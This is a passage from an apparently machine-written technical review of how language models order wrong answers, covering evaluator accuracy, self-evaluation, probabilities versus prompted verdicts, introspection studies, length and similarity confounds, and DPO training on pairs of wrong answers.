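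For GPT-4o, the size of the difference between two wrong answers matters less than whether one of them is nearly right. It did slightly better when one answer had two correct blanks and the other had one than when the other had none, although the second difference is larger.

GPT-4o's near-chance accuracy on pairs where one answer fills one blank correctly and the other fills none may be partly due to the proxy. In the film puzzle described earlier, an answer could name the right actor, Damon Wayans, and two wrong films in which he didn't appear. It would fill one blank correctly but satisfy none of the five facts. Another answer could name a different film by Julien Temple and an actor who was in it, which would satisfy two facts without filling any blank correctly. An evaluator could reasonably prefer the second answer, but the proxy would count that as an error. Llama 3 8B scored higher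 than GPT-4o on these pairs, which is another reason to doubt that they measure knowledge of the facts.

When all the answers were far from correct, the best evaluator in the test could hardly identify the least wrong one. An ordering is therefore most trustworthy when it picks out an answer that is close to correct.

### Does a model misjudge its own mistakes?

Yao and colleagues conclude that models judge their own wrong answers poorly. They report that GPT-4o's accuracy was 21.1% lower for scoring at M10, and 19.7% lower for filtered pairwise prompting, when it judged its own answers instead of other models'. The gap could come from a weakness in self-evaluation, or GPT-4o's wrong answers may be harder for any evaluator to rank, since it fails mostly on difficult questions.

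The other evaluators' results help distinguish between these explanations. The table averages scoring accuracy over biographies, COM2 and routes. It omits Knowledge Crosswords because GPT-4o gave so few wrong answers there.

| Evaluator | Answers by Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, M10 | Answers by GPT-4o, M10 | Answers by Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, M50 | Answers by GPT-4o, M50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.672 | 0.561 | 0.616 | 0.580 |
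| Gemini Pro | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.546 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.594 | 0.662 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.554 | 0.519 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.551 | 0.600 | 0.544 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.543 | 0.521 |

GPT-4o seems to have trouble evaluating its own answers mainly in the verdicts with the largest margins, where it gave one answer a much higher grade than another. At M10, it was the only evaluator that did worse on GPT-4o's answers. At M50, it lost only 3.6 points on them, about as much as GPT-3.5, and just one evaluator ranked them more accurately.

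Even at M10, the other evaluators beat GPT-4o mainly on COM2, where it scored 0.520 and they scored between 0.662 and 0.817. COM2 probably has only about 71 pairs, because eight of its ten published accuracies match whole numbers of correct verdicts out of 71. On routes, GPT-4o ranked its own answers slightly more accurately than any other evaluator did with grades, and on biographies its accuracy was in the middle of the group.

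The pairwise results don't suggest that GPT-4o is especially weak at judging its own answers. Averaged over the same three tasks, all six evaluators were less accurate on GPT-4o's answers than on the others. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 0.597 to 0.548, and Gemini Pro's dropped by about the same amount, from 0.564 to 0.514. GPT-4o was still the most accurate of the six on its own answers. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the authors' conclusion either, because its grades at M10 were somewhat more accurate on its own answers than on Llama 3 8B's.

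Yao and colleagues also suggest that weak models may be useful for judging strong ones, because Llama 3 8B averaged 0.649 on GPT-4o's answers. A quarter of the weight in that average goes to Knowledge Crosswords, where Llama got about eight of ten pairs right. Without that task, the average is 0.598, which is still higher than GPT-4o's own 0.561, but at M50 GPT-4o is ahead by almost six points. For someone who wants to keep only the most clear-cut pairs, a second model from another company looks like a sensible evaluator, but there is little evidence for choosing a weaker one.

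### Skill, confidence and fine-tuning

An evaluator that can solve a problem should be better at recognising when a wrong answer is nearly right. Yao and colleagues tested this by correlating preference accuracy with the evaluator's own accuracy on the task. They also correlated preference accuracy with the evaluator's confidence, computed from its answer probabilities.

| Method | Correlation with task accuracy | Range across tasks | Correlation with confidence | Range across tasks |
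|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, M10 | 0.280 | 0.115 to 0.800 | −0.172 | −0.655 to −0.082 |
| Scored, M50 | 0.254 | 0.344 to 0.730 | −0.077 | −0.760 to −0.374 |
| Pairwise, filtered | 0.303 | 0.123 to 0.732 | −0.205 | −0.723 to −0.325 |

All the correlations with accuracy are positive, and all those with confidence are negative. Yao and colleagues infer that models that do well on a task also rank its wrong answers well, and that overconfident models rank them less well.

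The overall correlations are weak, however. At a correlation of 0.280, task accuracy accounts for about 8% of the variation. Each correlation presumably uses 36 points (three evaluators, three generators and four tasks), or nine for a single task. With 36 independent points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and none of the overall correlations does. The points also aren't independent, because they come from only three evaluators. Any other difference between GPT-4o and the other two evaluators could produce the same pattern.

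A model can solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it. *S2J* (2025) compared how well models solved problems with how well they chose the better of two answers to them. The two abilities were correlated, but the models chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved. When they were given the correct answer, they chose correctly about 95% of the time. Part of the difficulty is therefore in applying what the model knows to the answers it is judging.

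Yao and colleagues also varied the evaluator's training. Seven versions of Gemma-7B, each trained on a different set of instructions, scored GPT-3.5's wrong answers. At M10, overall accuracy ranged only from 0.487 to 0.555, but accuracy on single tasks varied much more. On COM2, it was 0.679 for the version trained on Gemini-Alpaca and 0.343 for the version trained on LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples.

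They suggest that fine-tuning could make a model a better evaluator in particular domains. The figures support this only weakly, because the versions also differed greatly in how often they gave tied grades. For four of the seven versions, overall accuracy almost exactly doubled from all pairs to M50, as it would if at least half of the pairs tied. Accuracy rose only from 0.349 to 0.510 for the version trained on Gemini-Alpaca, so that version must have tied less often. On COM2, the accuracy of the version trained on scientific literature hardly changed, from 0.557 to 0.561, which suggests that it seldom tied there. An instruction set may change how a model uses the grading scale without improving its knowledge of the subject.

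### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with models released in 2025 or 2026. *Decomposing the Delta* trains newer models on pairs of wrong answers but doesn't compare ways of ordering them. It is therefore unknown whether scored prompting would still perform best with current models, though some recent studies are relevant to parts of the question.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether pairwise verdicts can rank models by accuracy without an answer key. For each question, drawn from one of five benchmarks, they showed an evaluator two models' answers and asked which it was more confident was correct, warning that the answers "may or may not be correct". They used the Bradley–Terry method to rank the models from these verdicts, then compared that ranking with the ranking by true accuracy. As an alternative, they had the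 evaluator label each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Pairwise prompting had its biggest advantage over direct labels when the evaluator was weak, and it did better for three of the four weak evaluators tested. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the small open model gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of questions correctly. Its pairwise judgements put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38.2% for its direct labels. With o3, which answered 59.3% correctly, direct labels did slightly better.

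This fits only loosely with the suggestion that pairwise prompting suits hard tasks. Direct labels have three values, so they discard more information than grades from 0 to 5. Many errors on single answers also cancel out in a ranking of whole models, as they do in proof grading.

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. These pairs alone still ranked the models fairly well, with a Kendall's τ of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. When both answers were wrong, the evaluator may therefore have tended to prefer the one from the more accurate model. It may have identified which answer was less wrong, but this result doesn't establish that.

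An experiment suggests that the evaluator may instead be reacting to repeated text. Some models repeat themselves after giving their final answer, and less accurate models do this more. The researchers took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning questions and added repeated text to one answer in each pair, leaving its content otherwise unchanged. When both answers were right or both were wrong, the repetition lowered o3's probability of choosing that answer from 0.65 to 0.29. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. So an evaluator may judge by presentation when the answers don't differ in correctness, as is always the case with two wrong answers. Removing repeated text before comparing them would be a simple precaution.

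A small result from competitive programming suggests that severity is harder to judge than correctness. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), an evaluator assessed written plans for solving programming problems, using an expert's plan as a reference. It agreed with a human expert on whether a plan was correct in 82% of 22 cases. The human expert considered seven plans incorrect, which is far too few to establish a rate. The evaluator agreed on the main cause of the error for five of them, but on its severity for only three.

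People can also find it difficult to order wrong answers. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) asked two professors which of two wrong options students would find more plausible. The professors were right on 71.7% of 60 questions, and a model trained for the task was right on 70%. These figures are close to GPT-4o's 0.709, but they measure accuracy at judging which mistake is more tempting. The professors also had to answer every question, whereas GPT-4o's figure covers only the tenth of pairs with the largest margins.

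## Whether probabilities and prompts measure the same preference

Preference accuracy measures how often a method agrees with the correctness proxy. It doesn't show whether the ordering is the model's own, or what the ordering represents. A valid method measures what it is meant to measure, which here could be which wrong answer a model is likely to write or which one it judges closer to correct.

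A method can be accurate without being valid, and vice versa. If GPT-4o compares two routes by adding up the road lengths, it will correctly prefer the route of length 8 to the one of length 11. But any evaluator that can add would reach the same verdict, so it doesn't show which route GPT-4o tends to propose. Conversely, if a misconception appears thousands of times in a model's training text, the model's probabilities may rank it above a near miss. That ordering is inaccurate but valid, because it correctly reflects what the model is likely to write.

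Validity matters to researchers who want to know what a model has learned, and to anyone who has to trust an ordering on questions without an answer key. Someone who only wants a correct ordering, and can test it against a key, doesn't need to know where it comes from.

Accuracy figures can't show whether two methods measure the same preference. If one method is right on 53% of pairs and another on 56% of the same pairs, they could agree on anywhere from 9% to 97% of them. Many of Yao and colleagues' accuracies are about this high.

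### The case for probabilities

Hu and Levy argue that a prompt tests both whether a model has a piece of knowledge and whether it can report that knowledge when asked, while probabilities test only whether it has the knowledge. They compared the two approaches on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether single sentences were grammatical, and choose the more grammatical of two sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy read the probabilities directly and tried three wordings of a prompt.

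The direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. The two measurements also correlated less as the task moved away from predicting the next word and as the prompt became more elaborate. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompt doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion).

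In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on comprehension puzzles about who kissed or avoided whom. Llama 2 70B gave the expected answer a higher log-probability than the alternative on every item, although prompted replies in an earlier study had suggested much weaker comprehension. Similarly, an evaluator that gives two wrong answers the same grade might still distinguish between them in its probabilities.

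### Do models report their own probabilities?

If a model's prompted replies draw on its own probabilities, those replies should predict its probabilities better than they predict another model's. But a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could pass this test without special access to its own workings. Song and colleagues therefore ask whether a model's replies predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

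They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were near twins, such as OLMo models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, the direct preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(s_1) - \log P(s_2)$$

For the prompted preference, the model had to answer "1" or "2". If $m_1$ is the log-probability of the reply that favours $s_1$ minus that of the reply that favours $s_2$, with $s_1$ shown first, and $m_2$ is the same difference with $s_2$ shown first, then

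$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 + m_2)$$

The first experiment used eight prompts and 1,048 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. Most models did well with both methods, but Cohen's kappa between the two methods was only about 0.25. This kappa counts every disagreement equally, unlike the weighted kappa used for proof grading.

Suppose both methods are right on 90 of 100 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 pairs. A kappa of 0.25 means they agree on between 86 and 87, a quarter of the way from 82 to 100. Each method makes ten errors, but only about three are on the same pairs. Two methods can therefore both be highly accurate and still fail on mostly different pairs.

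For the main test, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. They correlated each model's prompted preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. None of these correlations exceeded 0.25. A model's prompted preferences predicted another model's direct preferences better when the two models were more similar. They predicted the model's own direct preferences no better than this trend would suggest, and if anything slightly worse.

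A second experiment asked the model which of two continuations was better and had the same result. It used four sets of 1,000 items, taken from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two sets are the closest to a choice between two wrong answers, because neither continuation is correct. This means two methods can't agree merely because both found the right answer. Even on these sets, the model's replies showed no sign of special access to its own probabilities.

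### What models can learn to report

Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 70B was right 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompt, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was right 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained to predict GPT-4o instead, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%.

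They trained the models only on each model's most likely reply, but on one task the trained Llama could also predict how probable its other replies were, including the second and third most likely. Its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while another model trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. A model can apparently learn to report how it ranks answers it would rarely give. But the ability didn't extend to long outputs. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, which suggests that they would struggle with wrong answers containing written-out reasoning.

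Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the trained models have access to information that outsiders lack, but point out that a model could succeed by silently generating its reply and reporting the second character. They reserve the word "introspection" for models that represent their own internal states as internal states. Ranking answers doesn't seem to require introspection in this sense, because a silent simulation that gave the right order would be enough.

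Other evidence is mixed. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and others trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with particular words, and the model could then name those words when asked how it would begin. But the paper offers the simple explanation that the model had learned to associate the words with the prompt and gave them whenever the prompt came up. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged from a sentence whether the model that wrote it had used a high or low temperature. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, models judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

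There is little reason to ask an ordinary evaluator model which answer it would be more likely to write. If its weights are public, researchers can measure the probability of each answer directly. Otherwise, its reply may reflect what models in general would write rather than its own probabilities.

### The case for a considered judgement

Holtzman and colleagues' point about rare wordings also applies to rare answers. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that a model asked for a noble gas will write helium far more often than oganesson, whereas a good judge would accept both. They therefore ask the model whether an answer is correct and treat the probability of "yes" as the model's belief about that answer.

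They also work out how the two should be related in an ideally consistent model. Let $p_V$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$ being correct. To write $y$ when asked for a correct answer, the model must take it to be correct and then pick it from everything else it takes to be correct. Call the probability of the second step $u$. To write $y$ when asked for an incorrect answer, the model must take it to be incorrect and then pick it from the other incorrect answers, with probability $w$. This gives

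$$p_G = p_V\,u, \qquad p_{G'} = (1-p_V)\,w, \qquad \frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot\frac{w}{u}$$

where $p_G$ and $p_{G'}$ are the probabilities of writing $y$ in answer to the two requests. If a common word is equally easy to pick in both cases, $w/u$ is 1. Dividing $p_G$ by $p_{G'}$ then removes the effect of frequency.

The correction can reverse the order of two wrong answers. Suppose a model gives hydrogen a 1% chance of being a noble gas and radium, which it partly confuses with radon, a 10% chance. Because hydrogen is a common word, $u$ and $w$ are both 0.3 for hydrogen but 0.001 for radium. The model will then write hydrogen with probability 0.003 and radium with probability 0.0001, so hydrogen ranks first by a factor of 30. After the correction, hydrogen scores 0.01 and radium scores 0.11, so radium ranks first.

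Real models are not ideally consistent, and the assumption about $w/u$ looks doubtful for near misses. A model asked for an incorrect answer may well produce a tempting one, and the correction would then penalise the answers that should rank highest. On mixtures of right and wrong answers, the correction raised the correlation between answer probabilities and yes-or-no judgements on all three tasks, from 0.16 to 0.25 for following instructions, from 0.34 to 0.39 for programming, and from 0.32 to 0.48 for naming members of a category. A simpler correction, which divides by the answer's probability when no question is given, raised the correlation to 0.44 for following instructions and 0.50 for naming category members. It lowered the correlation for programming to 0.22, although the paper's text reports that both corrections helped on every task.

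The closest evidence on wrong answers comes from *RankAlign*, in which Rodriguez and colleagues correlated a model's log-odds of writing an answer with its log-odds of judging that answer correct. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation on a test of categories was 0.76 over all candidates but 0.45 over the wrong ones alone. On a test of synonyms, it was 0.58 over all candidates and 0.37 over the wrong ones. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from separating right answers from wrong ones. These figures pool wrong answers to many questions, so they don't directly measure how the model ranks two wrong answers to the same question.

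Whether probabilities or prompts are more accurate may depend on the size of the model. In Song and colleagues' grammar test, probabilities were more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompts were for larger ones. *UQ* reports that models' ability to check answers to hard questions has grown faster than their ability to produce them. Prompts also let a model reason before it answers. Hu and Levy note that this can correct errors, though the result may then be a new solution to the problem rather than a report of an existing preference.

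The best argument for prompting is that a prompt can specify the ordering one wants, for example that a nearer date is less wrong. A yes-or-no judgement, however good, orders wrong answers by their chance of being right, which isn't the same as their closeness to the right answer. A model that is certain a battle took place in 1415 should give both 1414 and 1815 almost no chance of being right, although 1414 is much closer. Rodriguez and colleagues' theory treats every answer as either correct or incorrect, and they leave partly correct answers to future work.

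### Two comparisons from 2026

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. In each pair, only one sentence followed the written standard. The models gave that sentence the higher probability 95.1% of the time on subject–verb agreement, which served as a control, but only 15.3% of the time on the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone. They preferred "Oleh" where the standard requires "Olezhe".

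Some of the other errors illustrate validity without accuracy. The test included 46 expressions for which Ukrainian speakers often use a form borrowed from Russian. The models got most of these right but scored below 50% on seven, and in those seven they preferred the form that people tend to use. Their probabilities seem to have matched common usage, which made the models wrong about the standard.

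Babarytskyi and colleagues compared probabilities with prompts only for the four models that chose the same sentence in both orders on more than 60% of pairs. For three of these models, the two methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, only the probabilities were right on 10.4% of pairs, and only the prompted verdict was right on 6.9%.

They say the two methods agree for the three models, but their test compares only how often each method is right when the other is wrong. If only the first method were right on 13% of pairs and only the second on another 13%, the test would show no difference, even though the methods disagreed on 26% of pairs. For Gemma, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.54, considerably higher than in Song and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because 300 of the pairs test the vocative, which the models mostly got wrong with both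 methods.

The 60% threshold may also have excluded useful verdicts. The 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet its accuracy was higher when prompted (84.6%) than by probability (80.1%). Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute the low consistency to a preference for one position. But they averaged the scores from both orders, which cancels any constant preference for a position, so most of the prompted accuracy must come from the sentences themselves.

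Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied what sentences imply without stating, such as when someone hears "The movie is good" and may infer that it isn't excellent. Cho tested three Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models on 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences per pair. The direct method compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after the original sentence. The prompts asked the model whether the inference followed, or which of the two sentences it could conclude.

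The item-by-item correlations between direct and prompted preferences ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. Prompting was usually more accurate, the opposite of Hu and Levy's result, and some Qwen models were nearly perfect when choosing between two sentences. But the expected sentence was always option 1, and Cho doesn't report swapping the options. Several Qwen models scored the same on every pair of words, as they would if they always answered 1. The direct method puts the expected sentence at a disadvantage, because that sentence always contains the extra word "not" and each extra word lowers a sentence's probability. The low correlations may therefore come from two different biases rather than two different kinds of knowledge.

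### What carries over to wrong answers

These comparisons all concern language, and none tests how a model ranks wrong answers to factual questions. Hu and Levy's preference for direct measurement may not apply to such rankings, because two wrong answers seldom express the same message, unlike the paired sentences in a grammar test.

The warning against treating the two methods as interchangeable applies to wrong answers too. Probabilities and prompts often disagreed on grammar, even though most models did well with both. Both methods are much less accurate on wrong answers, so fewer of their verdicts will match simply because both are correct. Song and colleagues' control is also relevant here. If a second model's probabilities predict an evaluator's verdicts as well as the evaluator's own probabilities do, the verdicts reflect something the two models share, such as training text or correct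 reasoning.

### Things that can look like a preference

An evaluator that appears to rank answers by correctness may instead be responding to their length. In the Ukrainian test, the vocative forms were on average 0.46 tokens longer than the forms the models preferred. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raised accuracy on the vocative from 15.3% to 32.3%, so length explained part of the error but not most of it. The same correction lowered accuracy on every other kind of pair, for example from 77.3% to 64.9% on borrowed expressions.

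Fluency can have a similar effect. In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), the instruction was to write an email with at least ten placeholders. A short, generic email with too few had a higher probability than one that followed the instruction. Prompted evaluators may also favour a more fluent answer, since errors are easier to overlook in well-written text.

The third confound is similarity between the evaluator and the generator. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy would produce. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, their observed agreement is

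$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions. The agreement expected from unrelated models depends on the average probability each gives to the correct option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$. With $n$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

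Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6 on four-option questions. Unrelated models would have an agreement of 0.41. If the actual agreement is 0.70, $\kappa_p$ is 0.49. $\kappa_p$ distinguishes between making the same mistake and making different ones, unlike measures that only record whether both models were wrong.

Nine models then judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine were more likely to approve the answers of models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions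 right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it can occur without a preference for a familiar style. A judge that shares a misconception with the generator will approve the resulting answer because it would have given the same one. The judges assessed one answer at a time, so the size of the effect on pairs of wrong answers is unknown, and Yao and colleagues found mixed results for models judging their own answers. But the mechanism would apply to pairs too. It would also make a prompted verdict agree with the evaluator's probabilities and with answer frequency, so agreement among the three methods could come from one shared mistake.

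### Checks to run before trusting an ordering

Each of the following checks detects a different fault.

| What drives the verdict | Swap the answers | Ask which is more wrong | Match the lengths | Change the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position of an answer | Detects it | Detects it | No | Perhaps |
| Whichever answer stands out, whatever the question | No | Detects it | Perhaps | Perhaps |
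| A rule that longer answers are better | No | No | Detects it | Perhaps |
| A misconception shared with the generator | No | No | No | Perhaps |

Rewording the prompt shows whether an ordering depends on the wording, and three or four versions are enough for this check. In *RankAlign*, the correlation over wrong candidates was 0.45 with the original prompts and 0.51, 0.36 and 0.21 with three other pairs of prompts. The wordings should all set the same standard, however. Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate a grammatical but bewildering sentence modelled on "Dogs dogs dog dogs", and the rating rose from 2 out of 7 to 7 when they asked for the ratings professional linguists would give. Both ratings may be valid, since the first predicts an ordinary reader's reaction and the second reflects a formal rule.

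One check is to ask the evaluator which answer is more wrong. If it picks the route of length 8 as better, it should pick the route of length 11 as more wrong. If it picks the same route for both questions, its choice probably depends on something other than correctness. Asking both questions in both orders takes four calls per pair, so a sample of a few hundred pairs is more practical than the full set.

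**Control for length and wording.** The simplest way is to recompute accuracy on pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. With an answer key, one can also fit a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(a_1 \text{ preferred})}{P(a_2 \text{ preferred})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{length} + \beta_2\,\Delta\text{proxy}$$

If $\beta_2$ is close to zero once length is included, the evaluator's apparent ability to recognise correct answers was mostly a preference about length. To test for fluency, one can rewrite both answers in the same plain style and see whether the verdict changes. Somebody should check a sample of the rewrites, since a model asked to rephrase a wrong answer may correct it.

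A second evaluator can be used to check the first one's verdicts. It should come from another company and, ideally, make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues' measure can help to choose one if there are some multiple-choice questions on the same subject. If the second evaluator reverses many verdicts, at least one of the two is unreliable, but even if they agree, they could both be making the same mistakes.

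**Compute agreement between methods on the same pairs.** This requires keeping the verdict of every method on every pair, including ties. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and agree on a share $g$ of pairs, with no ties, then their accuracy on the pairs where they agree is

$$\frac{a + b + g - 1}{2g}$$

Suppose each method is right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. If they instead agree on 85% of pairs, they are right on only 62% of those, so checking the second method adds almost no accuracy. High agreement between a prompted verdict and a probability ranking therefore doesn't show by itself that either is accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues' *RankAlign* training raised the correlation between the two over wrong candidates from 0.45 to 0.89 on the category test, but the model became slightly worse at telling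 right answers from wrong ones.

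## Training a model on preferences among wrong answers

An ordering of wrong answers can be useful as training data even if it contains mistakes. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on such orderings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. For a question $q$ with a preferred answer $a_c$ and a rejected answer $a_r$, DPO minimises

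$$-\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_c \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_c \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_r \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_r \mid q)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ is a constant.

Suppose the preferred route has length 8, the rejected route has length 11, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, $u$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred route by 2 and lowers that of the rejected route by 3, $u$ becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred route fell by 1 and that of the rejected route fell by 6, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore make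 both wrong routes less probable, and some of the probability they lose may go to the correct route of length 5.

Imitating the preferred answers doesn't work as well as training on the preferences. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate answers from weaker models lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO to prefer those same answers to ones from even weaker models raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5, although many of the answers were presumably correct.

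### What Llama 3 8B gained

Yao and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of wrong answers in each run. They ordered the pairs in one of four ways: filtered pairwise prompting of GPT-4o, GPT-4o scoring at M50, GPT-4o scoring at M10, or the correctness proxy. The answers came either from Llama 3 8B alone or from all three generators, which makes eight runs for each of the four tasks.

The table shows gains averaged over tasks and generators. "Less wrong" is the rise in the average proxy score of the answers that were still wrong, "more correct" is the rise in accuracy, and "better calibrated" is the fall in expected calibration error.

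| Source of the ordering | Less wrong | More correct | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pairwise, filtered | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o, scored, M50 | 0.062 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4o, scored, M10 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Correctness proxy | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| All runs | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.044 |

Accuracy rose most on shortest-path questions, from 14.2% to an average of 22.5%, and least on COM2, from 66.9% to 68.3%. Individual results are uncertain because the test sets had only about 62 questions per task, or 38 for routes, and every run used the same random seed.

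The gains on biographies may also come partly from shorter answers, since a model can raise its FActScore by writing less, and Yao and colleagues don't report how long the biographies were. When Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise hospital records in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, they guarded against this by pairing two summaries only if their numbers of checkable claims differed by at most six. The share of claims that conflicted with the records, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. The verifier used to order the pairs was unreliable on single claims (only about 29% of its strongest warnings were right), but adding up its verdicts over a whole summary still produced useful pairs.

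Training on pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (correct-over-wrong pairs) raised accuracy more than training on pairs of two wrong answers (wrong pairs). On the three tasks other than biographies, correct-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by 0.095 when Llama wrote the answers and by 0.133 when all three generators did, compared with an average of 0.043 for wrong pairs. Most of the difference came from Knowledge Crosswords, where accuracy reached about 0.80. On routes, the best run with wrong pairs reached 0.303, while correct-over-wrong pairs reached 0.153 and 0.268. Wrong pairs may therefore be most useful on tasks where the model rarely succeeds.

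Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of pair, partly because a mixture gave the best calibration. But the mixed run behind that claim has the same three results on routes as a run with wrong pairs only (0.806, 0.179 and 0.493), so somebody probably copied them by mistake.

Training on wrong pairs didn't help on SciBench (college science problems) or MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions). Accuracy fell in seven of eight runs, for example from 10.5% to 6.8% on SciBench. Yao and colleagues attribute this to these subjects lacking clear degrees of wrongness. GPT-4o may also have ordered the answers badly, but nobody can check this because neither task has a correctness proxy. This is a serious problem because the method is meant for tasks without such a check.

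The training method also mattered. On routes, two alternatives to DPO, SimPO and IPO, made the model collapse in six and four of six set-ups respectively, and two others left it worse than before. Yao and colleagues had tuned the settings for DPO but apparently not for the alternatives.

### Do better orderings train better models?

Yao and colleagues' results provide no good evidence that more accurate orderings produce larger gains, but they can't rule out a moderate link. The correlation between preference accuracy and gain was 0.260 for "less wrong", 0.002 for "more correct" and −0.013 for "better calibrated". If each correlation uses 32 runs, it would have to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant.

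Pooling the tasks also hides opposite patterns. The next table gives accuracy after training on Llama's own wrong answers, with the preference accuracy of the ordering in brackets.

| Source of the ordering | Knowledge Crosswords | Biographies | COM2 | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.555 | 0.027 | 0.669 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise, filtered | 0.627 (0.691) | 0.059 (0.689) | 0.690 (0.533) | 0.179 (0.602) |
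| GPT-4o, scored, M50 | 0.597 (0.733) | 0.043 (0.677) | 0.660 (0.544) | 0.203 (0.605) |
| GPT-4o, scored, M10 | 0.584 (0.793) | 0.075 (0.795) | 0.681 (0.534) | 0.292 (0.652) |
| Correctness proxy | 0.576 (1) | 0.108 (1) | 0.689 (1) | 0.182 (1) |

Accuracy after training rose with every increase in preference accuracy on biographies, but fell with every increase on Knowledge Crosswords. The test sets are so small that either pattern could be due to chance.

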